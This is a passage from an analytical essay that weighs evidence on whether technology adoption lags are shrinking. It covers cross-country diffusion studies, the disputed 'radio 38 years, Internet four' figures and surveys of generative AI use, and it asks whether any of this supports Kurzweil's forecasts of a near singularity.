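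Technologies invented ten years later had lags 4.3 years shorter on average, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950, which is good evidence that the speed-up did not begin with computers. The decline follows a straight line, the shape that also best fits Kurzweil's six points, and as they point out, it cannot go on forever.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries, and fitted an exponential trend:

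ln D = ρ + ω × (invention year − 1820).

Here ρ sets the lag for a technology invented in 1820, and ω is the proportional change in the lag for each later year of invention. Across all countries ω is −0.0106, so the lag falls by about 1.1% a year and halves every 65 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.0106). In the study's "Western" group of rich countries, which includes Japan, the lag falls by 0.76% a year and halves every 91 years. The fitted Western lag drops from 37 years for a technology invented in 1820 to 11 years for one invented in 1983.

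Part of the worldwide decline thus comes from poorer countries catching up. Kurzweil's chart covers only the United States, so the Western figure is the better comparison. It is slower than the roughly 60 years that a line through his six products gives.

The mix of technologies changed over these two centuries, from ships and railways to phones and computers, which can create a false trend. But lags also fell within particular fields. In transport, the average lag was 110 years for steam and motor ships, about 70 for railways, 36 for cars and 26 for passenger aviation. In steelmaking, it fell from 68 years for the processes of the 1850s to 13 for the oxygen furnace of 1950. The decline was less regular in communications, where the telephone took slightly longer than the telegraph (49 years against 46) and the lag dropped sharply only with the cell phone (14 years) and the Internet (six).

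The date when the data end matters less here than in the futurists' tables. Comin and Mestieri's data end in 2003, so the Internet, dated to 1983, could show a lag of up to 20 years, yet about nine in ten of their Internet estimates are nine years or less. But they have usable Internet estimates for only 42 of the 139 countries, and some of the others may have adopted it late.

### Arrival is not the same as use

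A technology can reach a country early and remain rare there. Comin and Mestieri therefore also estimate intensity of use, which is how much of a technology a country uses after adjusting for its income and for when the technology arrived. The average country uses technologies about 47% as intensively as Western countries do. The figure is 27% for cars and 34% for telephones.

While arrival lags were converging, the gap in intensity of use was widening. Outside the West, relative intensity is about 0.5% lower for each year later that a technology was invented. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, and Comin and Mestieri attribute most of the twentieth-century divergence to the growing gap in use. A short arrival lag is therefore a bad proxy for progress, since poor countries fell further behind even as technologies reached them sooner.

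One result seems to contradict this. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of use converge by about 4% a year for a typical technology. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. Both findings can be true, because countries may catch up on each technology as it ages and still end up further apart on newer technologies than they did on older ones.

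They also found that technologies do not follow a logistic curve when researchers measure how much people use them. The share of households with a television cannot exceed 100%, but the tonnage of steel and the number of phone calls have no such ceiling. A halving of the time a technology takes to spread from 10% to 90% of American homes is therefore not directly comparable with a halving of arrival lags across countries.

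### The newest country study

In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo repeated this analysis for the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization. They covered 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. They found that lags halve about every 62 years worldwide and every 102 years in advanced economies, close to the earlier results.

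Technologies with the same invention date can spread at very different speeds. Of three dated to 1973, cell phones and personal computers took 14 years on average to reach a country, and electric cars took 37. Solar power, dated to the silicon cell of 1954, took 56 years, longer than the telephone.

The electric car's lag hardly varies between countries, with a standard deviation of one year. It is counted from a General Motors prototype, and for decades almost no one in any country bought electric cars. Then buyers in many countries started at nearly the same time, once batteries were good and cheap enough. The 37-year lag measures how long engineers and manufacturers took to make the car worth buying, so it is almost no guide to how fast the car spread afterward.

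Fink and colleagues report that lags fall much more steeply for technologies invented after 1990. Lags shrink by 5.7% for each later year of invention, which halves them every 12 years. In advanced economies they shrink by 7%, which halves them every ten years, the pace Kurzweil claims. This is the best support for him in any of these studies, but it depends on three technologies, the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, introduced in 1991, 2001 and 2009.

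2G, 3G and 4G are successive versions of one service, and operators could put much of the new equipment on masts they already had. The average lag was eight years for 2G, seven for 3G and two for 4G, so nearly all of the fall came between 3G and 4G. The 2G data begin in 2000, nine years after the first launch, and produced usable estimates for only 23 of 110 countries. The result for advanced economies uses 12 observations, and Fink and colleagues advise caution about it.

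The data for the networks also differ from those for the other technologies because they count everyone within reach of a signal, so a villager who has never owned a phone counts toward 4G once the village has coverage. Developing countries have 135% of the advanced economies' intensity for 4G by this measure, but only 44% for the Internet, where the data count users. The steep trend shows that operators rolled out new networks quickly, but not that people took less and less time to start using them.

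For technologies from before 1990, lags halve only every 75 years worldwide. The abstract's statement that lags fell to 15 years for technologies since 2000 does not match the paper's averages of seven years for 3G and two for 4G. The 31 technologies do not include generative AI, though Fink and colleagues mention its rapid international spread in their conclusion.

### Did the Internet reach 50 million users faster than radio?

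The most popular version of the claim is that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million users, television 13 and the Internet four. *The Internet as Hyperbole* (Hannemyr, 2003) traced these numbers to a graph in a 1997 report by the investment bank Morgan Stanley. The US Department of Commerce put the graph's figures into a sentence in April 1998, and the American press was repeating them within days.

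Hannemyr concluded that the graph was wrong. It implies that only 28% of Americans used radio in 1960 and 25% used television, when nearly nine homes in ten had a television. He could not explain the discrepancy. The graph probably shows homes rather than people, since its figures are about 50 million for radio and 45 million for television, and the country had about 53 million households in 1960. If so, radio had to reach almost every American home to pass the 50 million mark.

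The test was much easier for the Internet. The Commerce Department counted from 1993, when the Mosaic web browser was released, to 1997, when estimates of users worldwide passed 50 million. It therefore compared American radio and television audiences with Internet users worldwide.

Hannemyr redid the count for all the media in the United States alone, starting each when it reached its lasting form. He chose 1878 for the telephone, when an exchange first let subscribers call each other, and 1920 for radio, when commercial broadcasting began. He started television in 1945, when the industry could make sets again after the war, and the Internet in 1989, when companies began selling access to the public.

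| Years after start | Radio | Television | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 million | 16 million | 6.1 million |
| 10 | 56 million | 80 million | 79 million |

Radio, television and the Internet each passed 50 million users in less than ten years, while the telephone took about 43. Hannemyr multiplied the number of connected households by their average size, so everyone in the home counts as a user. He notes that this probably exaggerates Internet use more than radio or television use, because fewer people in a household were able to use the Internet.

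Population growth makes a fixed number of users easier to reach. Fifty million people were about 41% of Americans in 1930 but 19% in 1997. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported in December that just over 50 million Americans were online and nearly 80% of the country was not. After ten years, radio had reached about 46% of the population, television 48% and the Internet 28%.

Kurzweil's chart also changes when Hannemyr's starting years are used. The next table combines those years with Cox and Alm's dates for when each medium reached a quarter of American homes.

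| Medium | Start | Quarter of homes | Lag, in years | Kurzweil's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1878 | 1911 | 33 | 35 |
| Radio | 1920 | 1928 | 8 | 31 |
| Television | 1945 | 1952 | 7 | 26 |
| Internet | 1989 | 1998 | 9 | 7 |

On these dates, the lag drops sharply once, between the telephone and radio, and doesn't shrink in the seventy years after that. The 1989 start date for the Internet is debatable, because few people without technical training could use it before Mosaic. Starting in 1993 cuts its lag to five years, two fewer than television's. But the Internet already had several million American users by 1994, whereas radio and television started with almost none. It also gained many more when online services such as CompuServe and America Online, with about eight million subscribers between them, connected to it in 1994 and 1995.

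People kept repeating the figures after the correction, changing 38 years to 37 and four to three, and applying them to Asia or the whole world. A Norwegian member of parliament cited the Internet's exceptional growth in arguing for a technology-friendly government. Hannemyr later found that an article in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, had quoted the popular belief he set out to refute and cited his paper as proof that the Internet *did* spread far faster than earlier media.

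### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from when each study starts counting. Most of the video recorder's 34-year lag in Cox and Alm's table passed before ordinary families could afford one. Van den Bulte starts counting after a product has caught on, which leaves out that wait, and by his measure video recorders were among the faster products.

Infrastructure produces the same pattern. Radio, television and the cellular phone needed transmitters before anyone had a reason to buy a receiver, yet Van den Bulte found that such products spread faster than others once they were in 5% of homes. He found the same for personal computers and video recorders, which had several competing standards early on. This is probably because the delays came before the 5% mark. Once a city had stations on the air, or buyers could see which standard was winning, people who had been waiting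 could buy.

A product that uses an existing network can skip some of that wait. Most American families who went online in the 1990s used a telephone line they already had, so the web's seven-year lag doesn't include the decades that companies spent wiring the country for telephones. This fits Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, but a network gives this advantage only to products that can run on it, so the telephone network didn't help solar panels spread.

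Almost all of these studies are also biased toward successes. Comin and Mestieri chose their 25 technologies from a database of 104, keeping major ones with good data for both rich and poor countries. They assume these represent all technologies of the period. Technologies that failed or are still spreading slowly rarely meet these criteria, so right truncation may exaggerate the speed-up here too.

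A study of the computer industry came closer to counting every launch, using a census of 600 manufacturers and 2,800 models. INFORMS, a society for operations research, reported in its news release *PC Product Lives Getting Shorter?* (1998) that sales of 8-bit personal computers took 11 years to peak and sales of their 16-bit successors took 14. Sales of 32-bit machines had not peaked by 1992. Two completed generations cannot establish a trend, but the longer time to peak is the opposite of the pattern Young reported for household appliances, even though the computer industry is known for rapid change.

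### How large is the speed-up?

The halving times below put the main results on one scale, though they time different things.

| Source | What it times | Halving time, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Van den Bulte | 10% to 90% of ceiling, US household goods | 34 |
| Comin and Mestieri | Invention to arrival, all countries | 65 |
| Comin and Mestieri | Invention to arrival, Western countries | 91 |
| Fink and colleagues | Invention to arrival, all countries | 62 |
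| Fink and colleagues | Invention to arrival, advanced economies | 102 |
| Fink and colleagues | Launch to arrival of 2G, 3G and 4G coverage, all countries | 12 |
| Kurzweil | Adoption times, as claimed | 10 |

If the time technologies take to spread halves every 34 years, they spread almost eight times as fast after a century. If it halves every 91 to 102 years, they spread about twice as fast. At Kurzweil's rate, a halving every decade, they spread about a thousand times as fast. Between 1946 and 1980, that rate would have cut the time for household goods from 13.8 years to 1.3, instead of to 6.9.

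The estimates are less precise than the sample sizes suggest. The usual 95% interval for the Western halving time is 74 to 119 years, but it treats hundreds of country-technology pairs as independent. There are only 25 technologies, and all the estimates for one technology share an invention date, so an error in that date shifts them all. The true range is wider, though a halving every decade would still be far outside it.

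Recent technologies are the fairer test of Kurzweil's claim, and the results are mixed. Coverage by new mobile networks arrived at roughly the pace he claimed between 1991 and 2009. Solar power, wind power and electric cars were spreading in the same years, but they had taken between 23 and 56 years to arrive.

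## How have later singularity and AI arguments used lag charts?

Since 2005, magazines, research organizations and investors have reprinted Kurzweil's adoption chart or drawn others like it, and since 2023 many of them have added AI as one of the fastest-adopted technologies. The main writers on the singularity rely much less on lags and argue mostly from the growth of computing power or from the idea that intelligent machines would improve themselves.

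### Reprints and new versions

The Economist redrew Kurzweil's data in March 2014 to mark 25 years since Tim Berners-Lee proposed the web. The same week, DeSilver republished the chart for the Pew Research Center under the headline "The ever-accelerating rate of technology adoption". Both articles used Kurzweil's numbers and added no new adoption figures, so they are not independent measurements of the trend, though a reader who saw both might take them for that. DeSilver also reported Kurzweil's forecast that human and machine intelligence will merge around 2045, and added that not everyone would go that far.

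In "Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating — Because It Actually Is" (2016), Alison Berman and Jason Dorrier repeated the general claim that technological change is accelerating. They were writing for Singularity Hub, a website run by Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded. Their main evidence was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and Kurzweil's 2001 essay, which predicted 20,000 years of progress in this century.

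The World Economic Forum's *A brief history of technology* (2018) used different data for its charts, from a collection of up to 40 series on the research website Our World in Data. The most striking case is the tablet computer, which went from almost no American homes to half of them in about five years. That count starts around 2010, when Apple released the iPad. Counting from 2002, when Microsoft launched a version of Windows for tablets, gives a lag of about 13 years. The Forum attributes the faster spread partly to newer products needing less infrastructure, and partly to consumers being better connected and less afraid of new technology.

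### What do singularity writers rely on?

Vinge's 1993 essay mentions a shrinking lag. He expected ideas to "spread ever faster" as the singularity approached. He recalled that when he began writing science fiction in the 1960s, it was easy to think of ideas that would take decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the lag seemed more like eighteen months. If "decades" means twenty years and he started counting in 1965, the lag halved every seven and a half years, which is faster than Kurzweil's rate. This is one novelist's impression, though, and Vinge joked that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

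He treated the shorter wait as a symptom of an approaching singularity. He expected one because computer hardware was steadily improving, and on that basis he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, tried to separate these arguments in "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007). The "accelerating change" school holds that technological change feeds on itself, so people who judge the future by the recent past will expect too little change. A stronger version adds that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, that can be used to predict when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky listed Kurzweil as an advocate, and Toffler with a question mark. To illustrate the school's view, he compared the pace of change today with the pace 500 and 5,000 years ago, rather than using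 innovation lags.

Yudkowsky belongs to the "intelligence explosion" school, which follows the British mathematician I. J. Good. In this argument, a machine that is better than people at designing machines designs a still better one, and so on. How quickly households adopted telephones has no bearing on whether that would work. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the strong versions of the schools conflict, because extending today's computing trend to 2099 assumes that machines smarter than people will not speed it up.

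Kurzweil also puts computing first in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when his 2005 book came out, which means the amount doubled roughly every 17 months. He keeps his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. The book also describes the spread of electricity, radio, television and computers through homes, but in a chapter about how technology has improved people's lives.

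### How AI joined the charts

The first AI figure added to the series was ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated it from website traffic in early 2023. It counts monthly visitors worldwide, and 100 million people are little more than 1% of the world's population.

A popular chart compares the two months ChatGPT took to reach a certain number of users with the much longer times Instagram, Spotify and Netflix took. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call it perhaps the most misleading chart of its kind. A social network is of little use until a user's friends join, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix launched with a limited catalog and a subscription fee. ChatGPT was free, and it was useful even to its first user. They add that two months is enough time for curious people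 to try a product, but not to reorganize their work around it.

They also argue that growth slowed sharply once the curious had tried it, which is true of 2023. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the number of users at 110 million in January 2024, barely more than the estimate for a year earlier. (The early estimate counts monthly users and the later figure probably counts weekly ones, so this comparison understates growth.) But the total rose to 350 million by December 2024 and 500 million by April 2025. The slowdown was temporary, which neither the two-month chart nor a chart ending in 2023 could have shown.

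*Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (Meeker, Simons and colleagues, 2025), from the venture capital firm BOND, includes a slide comparing how many years different technologies took to reach half of American households: 20 for the personal computer, 12 for the desktop Internet, six for the mobile Internet and three for AI. The slide credits the figures to Morgan Stanley. Mary Meeker was the bank's Internet analyst in 1997, when it published the graph behind the "50 million users" figures.

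The three older lags are about right for certain starting dates. Census surveys found a computer in 51% of homes in August 2000, 19 years after IBM launched its PC, and Internet access in about half of homes in 2001, 12 years after companies began selling it to the public. More than half of adults owned a smartphone by January 2013, five and a half years after the first iPhone came out in June 2007, according to PYMNTS's *Study Finds Americans Make AI a Daily Habit at Record Speed*. The 2026 article also adds AI to the series and concludes that adoption curves "keep getting steeper".

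The three-year figure for AI was a projection, since the slides are dated 30 May 2025, only thirty months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was slightly too long if one counts people instead of households, because about half of working-age adults were already using generative AI that spring.

If the four technologies date from 1981, 1989, 2007 and 2022, BOND's lags fall from 20 years to three over 41 years, halving about every 15 years. That halving time is much closer to Kurzweil's decade than is the 60 years given by a line through his own six products. But all four technologies come from the computer industry, and each one after the first uses devices or networks that people had already bought for an earlier one.

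Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, published a similar comparison in September 2025. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, call the speed of AI adoption unprecedented and compare it with three older technologies:

- Electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households after cities had it. Farms were the slowest part of the market, because power companies had to run long lines to few customers, so this lag is not comparable with one for the whole population.
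- The personal computer took 20 years from 1981 to reach most homes. The Census figures support this.
- The Internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two. This is right if the Internet dates from 1995, when the US government opened its main network fully to commercial traffic. It had already been on sale to the public for six years.

None of these older lags is a projection. The first two compare a machine or power line that a family had to pay for with a service that most people use for free on a device they already own.

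### How many Americans use AI?

The comparison with the Internet comes from the best American evidence, a series of surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), they added questions on AI to an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64, with about 5,000 respondents in each wave. They copied the wording of the Census Bureau's 1984 questions about computers so that the answers would be comparable.

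The respondents come from a commercial panel and are not a random sample. Bick and colleagues set quotas and weighted the answers to match a large government survey. Their estimates of ChatGPT use agreed with those from other surveys, including some that reached people without Internet access.

Bick, Blandin and Deming first estimated that 39% of adults used generative AI in August and November 2024. The final version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in 2026, raises this to 45% for late 2024. This six-point revision for nearly the same months is a better guide to the uncertainty than the sample size. Their latest figures, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (both 2026), run to the second quarter of 2026.

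| Quarter | Adults 18–64 who use it at all | Employed adults who use it for work |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| Second, 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% |
| Second, 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |

Use grew by about 26 percentage points a year from ChatGPT's release to August 2024, then by about 10 points a year. Some slowing is normal because the keenest people start first, but the early rate was still a poor predictor of the later one.

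The Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that Internet use was 20% after two years and personal computer use was 20% after three. Generative AI use was more than twice that after two years. The lead is smaller at work, where about a third of American workers used AI in 2024, compared with a quarter who used a computer in 1984, three years after the IBM PC came out.

The 1984 question counted people who worked at terminals connected to mainframes, which offices had owned long before the PC. Some of those workers should not count toward the PC's first three years, so AI's lead over the PC at work is probably larger than it looks. Dating the personal computer from 1975, as Kurzweil does, would widen the gap further, but for a reason unrelated to AI.

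### How much do they use it?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that many people have used AI, but object that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. They cite ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users turned to them on a given day.

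OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given that figure for users of the free version and 7% for subscribers. Both numbers rose severalfold within days of GPT-5's launch in August 2025 because ChatGPT began choosing the thinking model automatically. Few users had changed their habits, so a product change can also cause a quick rise in use.

Work hours are a better measure of intensity. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan contrasted the 40% of adults who used generative AI with the 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours in which they used it. The share of hours has since grown, from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Over the same period, the share of employed adults who had used AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. If those users work average hours, they used AI for about 15% of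 their working time at the start and 16% at the end. About three quarters of the growth in hours therefore came from more people using AI, and the rest from each user using it more.

Workers also use AI for only part of their jobs. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed almost 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which they did and which they did with AI. The researchers describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but no task has an adoption rate above 70%.

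AI use is highest for reading documents for technical information and preparing research reports (61% each), according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). No one reported using AI to drive a truck or collect specimens from patients. Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that people will use it more as they gain experience.

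Surveys of employers give lower figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, when about 41% of workers said they did. Census Bureau figures reported by *Fortune* put the share of firms at a quarter by December 2026. The Census gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a company with 100,000. A survey of executives that accounts for firm size puts 78% of the labor force at firms that have adopted AI, according to TechInformed, but many of those people may never use it themselves.

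Employees can also use AI without their employer's knowledge. A Gallup survey published in November 2026 found that 53% used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% did so daily. Survey results also differ on whether use is rising or falling. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) tracks three surveys of AI use at work, one of which shows a recent fall. It also finds that only about a quarter of generative AI users use it every day, which would be about 15% of working-age adults.

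The date when AI reached Kurzweil's threshold of a quarter depends on which quarter one means.

| Measure of AI use in the United States | When it reached a quarter |
|---|---|
| Working-age adults who use it at all | Before August 2024 |
| Employed adults who used it for work in the past week | By late 2024 |
| Firms that use it | Late 2026 |
| Employees who use it daily at work | Not yet (16% in late 2026) |
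| Work hours in which people use it | Not yet (6.3% in mid-2026) |

The older products on the chart have the same problem to a lesser degree. Households with a television in 1950 had it on for about four and a half hours a day on average, so adoption by a quarter of homes meant a lot of viewing. A person who asks a chatbot one question a month counts toward AI adoption just as one of those households counted toward television adoption. But the standard for the Internet was not much stricter, since a household counted as soon as one member went online at home.

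AI use also differs greatly between firms. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top 10% of its business customers by usage generate 8.3 times as much text and code per active user as typical customers.

The gap between countries is larger. Appel and colleagues found people using Claude in more than 150 countries two and a half years after Anthropic released it. But Singapore used it 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict, and Nigeria 0.2 times as much, a 23-fold difference. Comin and Mestieri found the same pattern in older technologies, which reached poor countries with shorter and shorter lags while the gap in use grew.

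### Where does AI fall on Kurzweil's line?

Epoch AI compared ChatGPT with the trend for household technologies. It measured how many years each technology took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of American homes, then fitted trend lines and extended them to 2022. The time to 70% fell from about 40 years in 1900 to 17 in 2000, halving about every 80 years. The time to 10% did not fall, so in these data newer products spread faster only after they had reached 10% of homes.

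Extending the lines implies that a product introduced in 2022 would take about eight years to reach 10% of homes and ten and a half years to reach 30%. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT took just under two years to reach weekly use by 10% of Americans, and about six more months to reach 30%.

The second estimate looks too high. Epoch AI estimates American users by multiplying the worldwide total by the American share of visits to the website, which was 15.7% in March 2025. At that share, 30% of Americans would mean about 650 million weekly users worldwide, but Epoch AI's own table lists 500 million in April. A Pew survey early that year found that only 34% of adults had *ever* used ChatGPT. An error of several months still matters little, because the trend predicts ten years.

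Epoch AI fitted its lines only to technologies that had reached 70% of homes by 2005. This excluded the Internet and any recent technology that was spreading slowly, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it biases the sample.

The line through Kurzweil's six products predicts that a product launched in 2022 will take 7.2 years, until early 2030, to reach a quarter of the population. Generative AI reached that share by August 2024. Adults aged 18 to 64 are about 60% of Americans, so if 44.6% of them used it, they made up about 27% of the population, even if no child or older person used it. The lag was therefore at most 1.7 years, counting from ChatGPT's launch.

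ChatGPT was not the first product of its kind, however, because OpenAI had offered an earlier language model, GPT-3, to software developers since 2020. Both use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Frank Rosenblatt had demonstrated a simple neural network, the perceptron, in 1958. The last column of the table shows the halving time with AI added to Kurzweil's six products as a seventh point.

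| Counting from | Years to a quarter, at most | Years the line predicts | Halving time with AI added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 1.7 | 7.2 | 40 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 4 | 7.4 | 49 |
| The transformer, 2017 | 7 | 7.7 | 58 |
| The perceptron, 1958 | 66 | 15 | 70 |

The choice of starting date moves AI from one end of the chart to the other. AI spread at least four times as fast as the trend line predicts if it is dated from ChatGPT, but it falls almost exactly on the line if it is dated from the transformer. If it is dated from the perceptron, it took two years longer to spread than the airplane, the slowest product in the Dallas Fed's table. Even the most favorable date leaves the halving time at 40 years.

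Comparing ChatGPT only with the web gives a much faster rate of decline. The time taken to reach a quarter of Americans fell from seven years to 1.7 in 31 years, so it halved about every 15 years. If it had halved every decade, as Kurzweil claims, AI would have reached a quarter of Americans in about ten months. ChatGPT probably took somewhat longer, since Pew's surveys found that 23% of adults had used it by February 2024, nearly 15 months after its release.

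Epoch AI rejects the earliest dates for AI because language models from before about 2020 were much worse than today's. That is reasonable, but the same rule should apply to the other technologies on the chart. The television of 1926 showed a tiny, flickering picture, and the first personal computers of 1975 came as kits with switches instead of a keyboard. Someone who dates AI from the first version that ordinary people wanted should date television from about 1946 and radio from 1920.

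With those dates, television took six years to reach a quarter of homes and radio took eight. ChatGPT was still several times faster than either. But a radio or television was a major purchase for a family, while only about 20 million of ChatGPT's 500 million users paid for it in April 2025.

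## Would shrinking lags show that AGI is near?

Readers usually meet the inference from shrinking lags to AGI as a chart followed by a date. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Innovation lags have shrunk.
2. They shrink exponentially.
3. Shorter lags mean faster technical progress overall.
4. The trend will continue.
5. AGI requires no more progress than the trend will bring in the next few decades.

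If all five are true, AGI is near. If any is false, AGI may still be near, but the lag charts give no reason to expect it.

Lags have shrunk on most measures, but it is much less certain that they shrink exponentially, and the fitted halving times are several decades. To test the rest of the argument, suppose Kurzweil is right that lags halve every ten years.

### Do shorter lags mean faster progress?

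Kurzweil treats the speed of adoption and the speed of progress as one quantity, but they can differ.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubts that technology has sped up at all. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he compares his life with his grandmother's, which lasted from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw electric light, cars, airplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer arrive, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen mainly the information age and the birth-control pill. If he is right, the greatest changes came when the lags on Kurzweil's chart were longest.

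One family's experience is weak evidence, and another observer would choose other inventions. A reader of the article replied with a list of dozens of changes since about 1957, including pacemakers, container shipping and GPS. The child mortality figure is stronger evidence, but once most children survive, later inventions can't save nearly as many, however good they are.

Economists have a more systematic measure called research productivity, which is the progress that a given amount of research yields. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. They contrast this with the doubling that believers in AGI expect, but total progress can speed up even while research productivity falls, if people do enough extra research.

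If research productivity halves every 13 years, research effort has to double every 13 years just to keep progress steady. For the pace of progress to double every decade, effort has to double about every five and a half years. AI systems might supply that much research, but then the forecast would depend on what AI can do rather than on how quickly Americans adopted earlier technologies such as the telephone.

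### Will the trend continue?

Even if lags measure progress, the forecaster must still extend the trend into the future. That was the issue in Kurzweil's 2005 exchange about "Countdown to Singularity", his straight-line chart of milestones. The chart shows how long ago each milestone happened and how long the next one took to follow. For example, cells came two billion years after the origin of life, and the web came 14 years after the personal computer.

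Kurzweil drew a second version from 15 lists of milestones and took their agreement as evidence that the acceleration did not depend on his own choices. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who had collected the lists, criticized this evidence in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He explains that he had supplied the dates for one list himself and that another consisted of his own guesses. Kurzweil had also counted an average of 13 of the lists as an additional source.

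Kevin Drum, the Washington Monthly blogger, noticed that the line on the first chart stopped about thirty years before the present. He extended it to the previous month and got major inventions a week apart, which implied that the singularity should have been imminent, not forty years away. The one-week figure depends on where Drum stopped. A logarithmic axis of time before the present never reaches zero, so extending the line to the previous day would have put major inventions a few hours apart.

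In his email reply, Kurzweil said that a forecaster may extend a chart like his adoption chart, provided that the trend will not level off. He said he had checked whether it would by studying the limits that matter and energy place on computation and communication.

Those limits have little to do with how fast people adopt new products. If lags halved every decade from the web's seven years, a product launched in 2045 would reach a quarter of Americans in about two months, and one launched in 2091 would take two and a half days. In his email, Kurzweil gives no reason to think that people could adopt products that quickly.

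In his book, Kurzweil does answer a related objection, that change will eventually become too fast for humans to follow. He replies that machine intelligence will take over and keep the acceleration going. He may be right, but then it is circular to forecast advanced AI from the trend, because the trend can continue only if advanced AI arrives.

### Is the singularity always near?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, takes Drum's point further. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he argues that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the milestone chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800. Charts drawn when people built the first cities or invented radio would also have put the singularity in their own time.

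A straight line of the kind Kurzweil drew means that the gap after each event is a roughly constant fraction of the event's age. The gaps therefore shrink to nothing at whatever date the ages are counted back from. Moving that date hardly affects the older points. Counting from 2045 instead of 2005 makes a 10,000-year-old event 10,040 years old, a difference too small to see on the chart. Only the last few milestones could help to choose between the two dates, and their importance is the hardest to judge.

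Kelly's example has a weakness. Few of Kurzweil's milestones fall shortly before 1800, so Franklin could not have drawn a straight line up to that year without adding recent events. People of the time would probably have suggested some, such as the hot-air balloon and vaccination, since recent inventions tend to look important. But Kelly does not test this with a list from the period.

He makes a similar point about ordinary exponential curves, which seem to shoot upward at the end wherever one stops drawing them. Kurzweil writes that technology is reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes explosive. Modis drew one exponential curve at several vertical scales and showed that the knee could appear at time 70 or at time 7. An exponential curve has no special moment, so its shape can't date a singularity. This doesn't refute acceleration itself, since exponential growth would still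 bring more change in each decade than in the one before.

Some critics have gone too far in the other direction. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the next twenty years' worth of progress, at the rate of 2000, would take 14 years and the twenty after that only seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess continues the sequence with ever-shorter periods and argues that the reasoning, taken literally, quickly becomes absurd. If each period were half as long as the last, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Kurzweil's rounded figures suggest this halving, but his law does not imply it. If the rate of progress doubles smoothly every decade, the successive periods last about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and progress never becomes infinite.

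### Do exponential trends turn into S-curves?

Nordmann thinks extrapolation would be a mistake even if technology had accelerated. He accepts that Moore's law worked well for decades, but points out that chipmakers adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it. No industry has a comparable plan for adoption times across all of technology.

Nordmann's example is communication between brains and computers. People could send a computer two bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that it would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that sending each bit took great concentration, and that engineers would need to know far more about how thoughts correspond to processes in the brain. He was right to doubt the 2020 date, but by 2023 two American research teams had built implants that let paralyzed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute,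 about half the speed of normal conversation.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis argues that growth in nature is logistic rather than exponential, following the same type of S-curve that Van den Bulte fitted to household goods. Early on, the logistic curve looks almost the same as an exponential. The two differ by 15% only when growth has reached 13% of its ceiling, which leaves room for about a sevenfold increase. A forecaster with only early data therefore cannot tell which curve a trend is following.

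Kurzweil argues that one S-curve replaces another, and Modis replies that the whole succession also follows an S-curve. Kurzweil accepts that growth must end eventually, so they disagree mainly about when.

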